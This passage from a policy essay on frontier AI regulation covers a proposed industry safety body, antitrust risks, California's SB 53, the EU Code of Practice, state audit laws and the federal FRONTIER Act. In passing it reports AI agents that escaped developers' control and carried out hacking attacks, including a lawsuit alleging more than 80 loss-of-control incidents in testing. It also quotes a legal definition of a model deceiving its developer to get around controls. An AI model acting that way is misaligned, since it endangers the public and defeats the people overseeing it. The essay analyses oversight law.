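The scheme depends on finding money elsewhere. Congress could supply it but could also cut it off, and charitable donors have their own priorities. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recognise that expertise would be harder to separate than funding, since much of the talent now works for private companies. A specification writer on leave from a developer might still think like a developer, even if someone else paid her salary. Even so, the separation would be a clear improvement on the Authority as reported, which would write standards for its own founders without government approval. FINRA's members also fund its rule-making, but the SEC can reject or rewrite the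 rules.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy raise another danger that FINRA has never faced. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its test results would themselves be national security secrets. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, which gives his warning some weight. If the body handed such results to the intelligence agencies, the public could no longer see them. But the body would miss the risks it was meant to find if it avoided dangerous topics so as not to produce secrets.

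### Rivals, open models and antitrust

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails. The Straits Times reported that his objection was about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

Hassabis had tried to answer this objection in advance by proposing to exempt models below the frontier, including those from most start-ups and universities, and to give open-source developers seats on the board. But a start-up would lose its exemption once its model was good enough to compete with Google's. The body would also set the thresholds, so established companies could influence which rivals had to wait for a review.

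Developers of open-weight models cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, which is a good reason to test it before release. But a cautious reviewer might also reject an open model and pass a closed one with the same flaw, because the closed model's developer could fix it later. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. He may be right, but his company sells access to closed models.

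An older dispute about electrical wiring shows how safety and self-interest can mix. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical cables, faced competition from a cheaper plastic version, which they argued was a fire hazard. They recruited about 230 people to join the private association that wrote the national electrical code, and the association voted 394 to 390 at its meeting to reject plastic conduit. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the leading steel conduit maker was not immune from antitrust liability for packing the meeting.

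Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission has the same suspicion about the antitrust waiver that Amodei requested. According to Fladgate, he warned that seeking a waiver while lobbying for new regulation could look like "moat digging". OpenAI believes developers do not need a waiver.

The antitrust risk to the Forum's members depends on what they agree to do. They have exchanged warnings since 2025 under rules their lawyers wrote to comply with antitrust law, and agreeing on common testing methods is also fairly safe. An agreement to slow down is much riskier, because competitors would be jointly limiting what they offer customers. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

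A public supervisor might have reduced this risk. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust challenge because Congress had given the SEC power to oversee them. The Authority would not have this protection if it coordinated a slowdown without public supervision. By declining to supervise the body, the White House has made it harder for the companies to coordinate a slowdown, the most ambitious part of Hassabis's proposal.

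### Acceptance outside the United States

Hassabis hoped that an American body would lead to shared international standards. Kahn thinks this could happen because foreign developers that wanted American customers would have to pass the same tests, and other governments might rely on the results, as many rely on the FDA's decisions about drugs. But the tests would have this influence only if the law required developers to pass them before entering the American market, and the Authority, as reported, could not exclude anyone. Even compulsory tests would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own army.

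Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. They also doubt that the public would trust a body that tested only for the dangers companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

Other governments are pursuing oversight of frontier AI without waiting for the Authority. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight. In November, Australia announced plans for its own regulator. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), developers operating there would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, and would face "significant penalties" for non-compliance. The government has not yet published a bill,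 a start date or a definition of the models covered. If the Authority produced a sound definition of an incident early in 2027, Australia could use it without accepting the Authority as a judge.

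## Laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks

California has had a frontier AI law in force since 1 January 2026, while Australia is still planning its rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, 2025). Like Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, SB 53 makes a company's own safety rules legally binding, but it doesn't require a public agency to approve them first.

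### The clauses of SB 53

Most of the duties in California's SB 53 fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the full text.

| Subject | What a large developer must do | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
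| Framework | Publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use of models | The thresholds, the safeguards and how much to use outsiders |
| Changes | Review the framework yearly, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days | Whether the new text is stronger or weaker |
| Release | Publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the part outsiders played | Whether to release the model |
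| Internal use | Send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk every three months | Whether to set another "reasonable schedule" |
| Incidents | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Its first judgement of whether an event qualifies |
| Honesty | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework | How much to say beyond the required documents |

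The penalty for a breach is up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law covers only risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Like OpenAI's own criteria, this threshold leaves out harms that build up gradually.

The whistleblower clauses forbid retaliation and require a large developer to run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff, send monthly updates on its response to anyone who reports a concern, and share reports with its directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

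### A developer that lowers its own standard

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model with advanced hacking abilities until its safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse. If the developer releases such a model when the safeguards stop only 80%, it has failed to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty.

Now suppose that on 1 March the developer lowers the figure in its framework to 75%. It releases the model on 10 March and publishes the new framework, with a justification, on 31 March. SB 53 does not clearly forbid this. The law requires the developer to justify the change, but it does not require any official to find the justification convincing.

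The developer could still break the law by lying about why it made the change, or by claiming on 10 March that it had met the old standard. Leaving the 95% promise on its website until the end of the month might also mislead the public, and a court could treat that as a violation. The new text also would not excuse a release before 1 March.

About eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. By then it had written a separate compliance framework for California. OpenAI likewise later published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework. A promise that appears only in a company's voluntary policy may therefore not be binding under SB 53. The statute defines a framework broadly, so the attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy also qualifies as one, but no court is known to have ruled on this.

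Even an unchanged framework can be hard to enforce if its wording is vague, and a developer that benefits from vague wording has little reason to make it clearer. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cyber risk, and the group argued that its framework therefore also required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The attorney general has not publicly taken a side.

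### Incidents the law may miss

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

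The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. It might fit the category for deception, but OpenAI could dispute both the deception and the increase in risk. The Medicare breach fits even less well. On 18 September 2026, Newsom asked experts to consider extending the reports to cover loss-of-control events, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Their recommendations were due by 16 November.

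The public will not see the individual reports, because California's public records law does not apply to them. From January 2027, the state's emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary each year. Because only a few companies report, the office may have to keep the summary vague to avoid identifying them.

### California turns to older laws

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Prosecutors could bring SB 53 into the case, because the unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices.

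California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). If so, investigators with legal powers learnt about many incidents that OpenAI hadn't made public. But the state served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and complains that the company still hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

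The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending each day to review its agents' past activity. A court could count violations differently, and the state is also seeking any profits OpenAI made from the alleged practices. The most important remedy may be an order to change how OpenAI tests its models. Florida's attorney general has separately asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless it accepts third-party oversight, among other conditions (Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*).

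OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to fix it (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet decided who is right, and no penalty under SB 53 itself has become public.

### Europe's Code of Practice

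In the European Union, officials can judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and a company cannot remove them by rewriting its framework.

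A Code of Practice sets out in detail how developers can meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office organised the work, and 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text between autumn 2024 and July 2025. More than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others contributed.

Model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that this gave the companies privileged access. Reporters Without Borders quit the process in March 2025 because it thought the draft neglected the public's need for reliable information. The drafters had good reason to ask developers whether the tests were practical, but they had no special reason to let developers decide which dangers mattered.

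The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By early August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed all three. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

A company that signs the safety chapter writes its own framework and decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it must address four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must also give the AI Office its framework and a report on each model. It normally has to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

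Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it is meeting its duties under the Act, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Meta, which has not signed, has the same duties but must show another way that it meets them.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission is not known to have fined anyone or ordered a model's withdrawal in the first four months.

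If the developer in the example above lowered its standard from 95% to 75% in Europe, the Commission could decide that 75% was too low, even if the developer followed its new framework exactly. The Commission would need enough expertise to defend that judgement. The Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a research model that a company uses only internally.

### Who hires the auditor

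Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Apart from the audit requirement, the act closely follows the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a developer with revenue above $500 million must hire a third party each year to check its compliance. Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

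California, by contrast, regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors who check compliance with the state's AI laws to register with the Government Operations Agency. These auditors may not have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity, or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the work being audited. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of "independent verification organisations", which must demonstrate their expertise to the agency.

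AB 1405 set a January 2029 deadline for the register, but Newsom ordered the agency to open it in 2027. He also asked experts whether verifiers should work inside frontier companies and whether the government should verify a "kill switch" for their models.

SB 813 gives companies one reason to pay for a voluntary audit. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat it as a point in the company's favour. That could encourage companies to look for problems early, but it could also encourage them to choose lenient auditors.

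New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not require an audit. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also sets up an office within New York's financial regulator to oversee developers.

| Law | Outside check | Who chooses and pays | Who accredits the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory yearly audit from 2028 | The developer | No state scheme reported |
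| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary | The company that wants an audit | The Government Operations Agency |
| New York RAISE Act | No compulsory audit | – | – |
| EU Code of Practice | Normally required of companies that sign the safety chapter | The developer, though the Commission can also appoint its own experts | No scheme for developers' evaluators |

None of the three states takes the choice of auditor away from the developer, although the history of credit ratings suggests that doing so is the most important step. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislators are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors. At the meeting the article covers, Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said that lawmakers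 must first define what an audit would measure. He has a point, because the Illinois audits check only compliance, which leaves the same gap as the White House Accord's audits.

### Australia's planned regulator

Australia's plan of 10 November 2026 would require companies to publish safety frameworks, secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, accept independent evaluation, report incidents and respond as the government updates its standards. A new regulator would enforce the rules with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. If the regulator could set minimum standards, a company could not avoid them by lowering its own.

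The government has also agreed to explore "limited use protections". According to Piper Alderman, these would restrict officials from using information a company volunteers about an incident as evidence against it. This might have encouraged OpenAI to report the Medicare breach sooner. But if the protection were too broad, a company could report its worst failures mainly to shield itself. The review that followed the breach also recommended exploring protection for reports of near misses, because such reports would be more useful for preventing accidents than for punishing anyone.

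### Congress and the fight over state laws

Federal law could still override all three state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also tried to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws.

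The White House has also pressured states directly. In February 2026 it told a leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican bill requiring public safety plans from large developers was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without opposition but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would add three powers that SB 53 lacks:

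- A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.
- The largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time, to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. "Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.
- The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a company that broke an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day.

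A verifier that found such a risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours. A public official would make the final decision, which should avoid the constitutional doubts raised in the Alpine Securities case. But the developer would still choose its own licensed verifier, and the verifier would have plenty of room for judgement when weighing benefits against risks.

In exchange, the bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The July summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the laws the bill targets. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed a "floor", which would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

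The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress while Trump remains president. The parties have some chance of agreeing on frontier safety, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Other proposals range from compulsory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. At the meeting Keith covered, neither the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

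### What the companies lobbied for

Developers and their trade groups have often taken different sides. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, though it preferred a federal law. A month earlier, OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat a company as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Code or an agreement with the federal testing centre. SB 53 includes a much narrower version of this idea. A company can meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal standard, but only if the state has found that standard at least roughly as strict as its own.

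OpenAI also announced its support for SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day Newsom signed them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had opposed both because it feared a separate Californian auditing regime. Other technology trade groups opposed SB 813 too. Support on the day of signing counts for less than support while a bill might still fail, although OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements that same day.

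CCIA has pressed for a single national standard and opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut, which still became law. Using its own assumptions, the group estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Smaller companies may well struggle with 50 different sets of rules, but that argument for a single standard is weaker for frontier AI laws, which apply to few companies and closely resemble one another.

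People in the industry have also spent money on elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to override state laws.

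### Do these laws only confirm what large companies already do?

Some of the best evidence for this criticism is in SB 53. In its opening section, legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". The legislators then copied the main parts of those frameworks into law and let each company decide what to put in them. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it noted that the requirements would formalise much of what it and other developers already did.

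The law still constrains a company that loses interest in safety. The company can weaken its framework, but it can't legally withdraw it, hide a material change for long or lie about following it. It must also assess risks from internal use, including those from models that voluntary tests before release could miss. European law seems to have changed companies' priorities too, since OpenAI is again addressing the risk of harmful manipulation.

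Another version of the criticism is that the laws protect large companies from competition. The American laws seem unlikely to do that at present, because their heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. A start-up might reach that level before it could build a large compliance department, but it would be a substantial business by then. Exempting smaller companies creates a safety problem, because one of them could build a dangerous model without having to publish a framework. SB 53 says that legislation covering smaller developers might be needed later.

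### Do they supply the enforcement that pledges lack?

In principle, these laws can hold developers to their own safety frameworks. If a company wrote the White House Accord's promise of an outside audit into its framework under California law and then failed to hire an auditor, California's attorney general could sue. Having made the promise to the president would not by itself be grounds for a suit.

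The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day. Losing just 4% of one day's revenue by delaying a model would cost it more than the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The European maximum for the same company would be $300 million, which is large enough to affect its decisions if managers believe the Commission would impose it.

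A lawsuit can also bring bad publicity, drive away customers and expose internal documents, so companies face more pressure than the fine alone. But fines for broken promises give companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to stopping 95% of attacks can lose in court if it stops 94%, while one that promises only "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to sue. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could limit this problem by keeping companies from lowering their frameworks below a federal standard. Its fines of up to $1 million a day for breaching the transparency and audit rules would also make it more expensive to leave a violation uncorrected.
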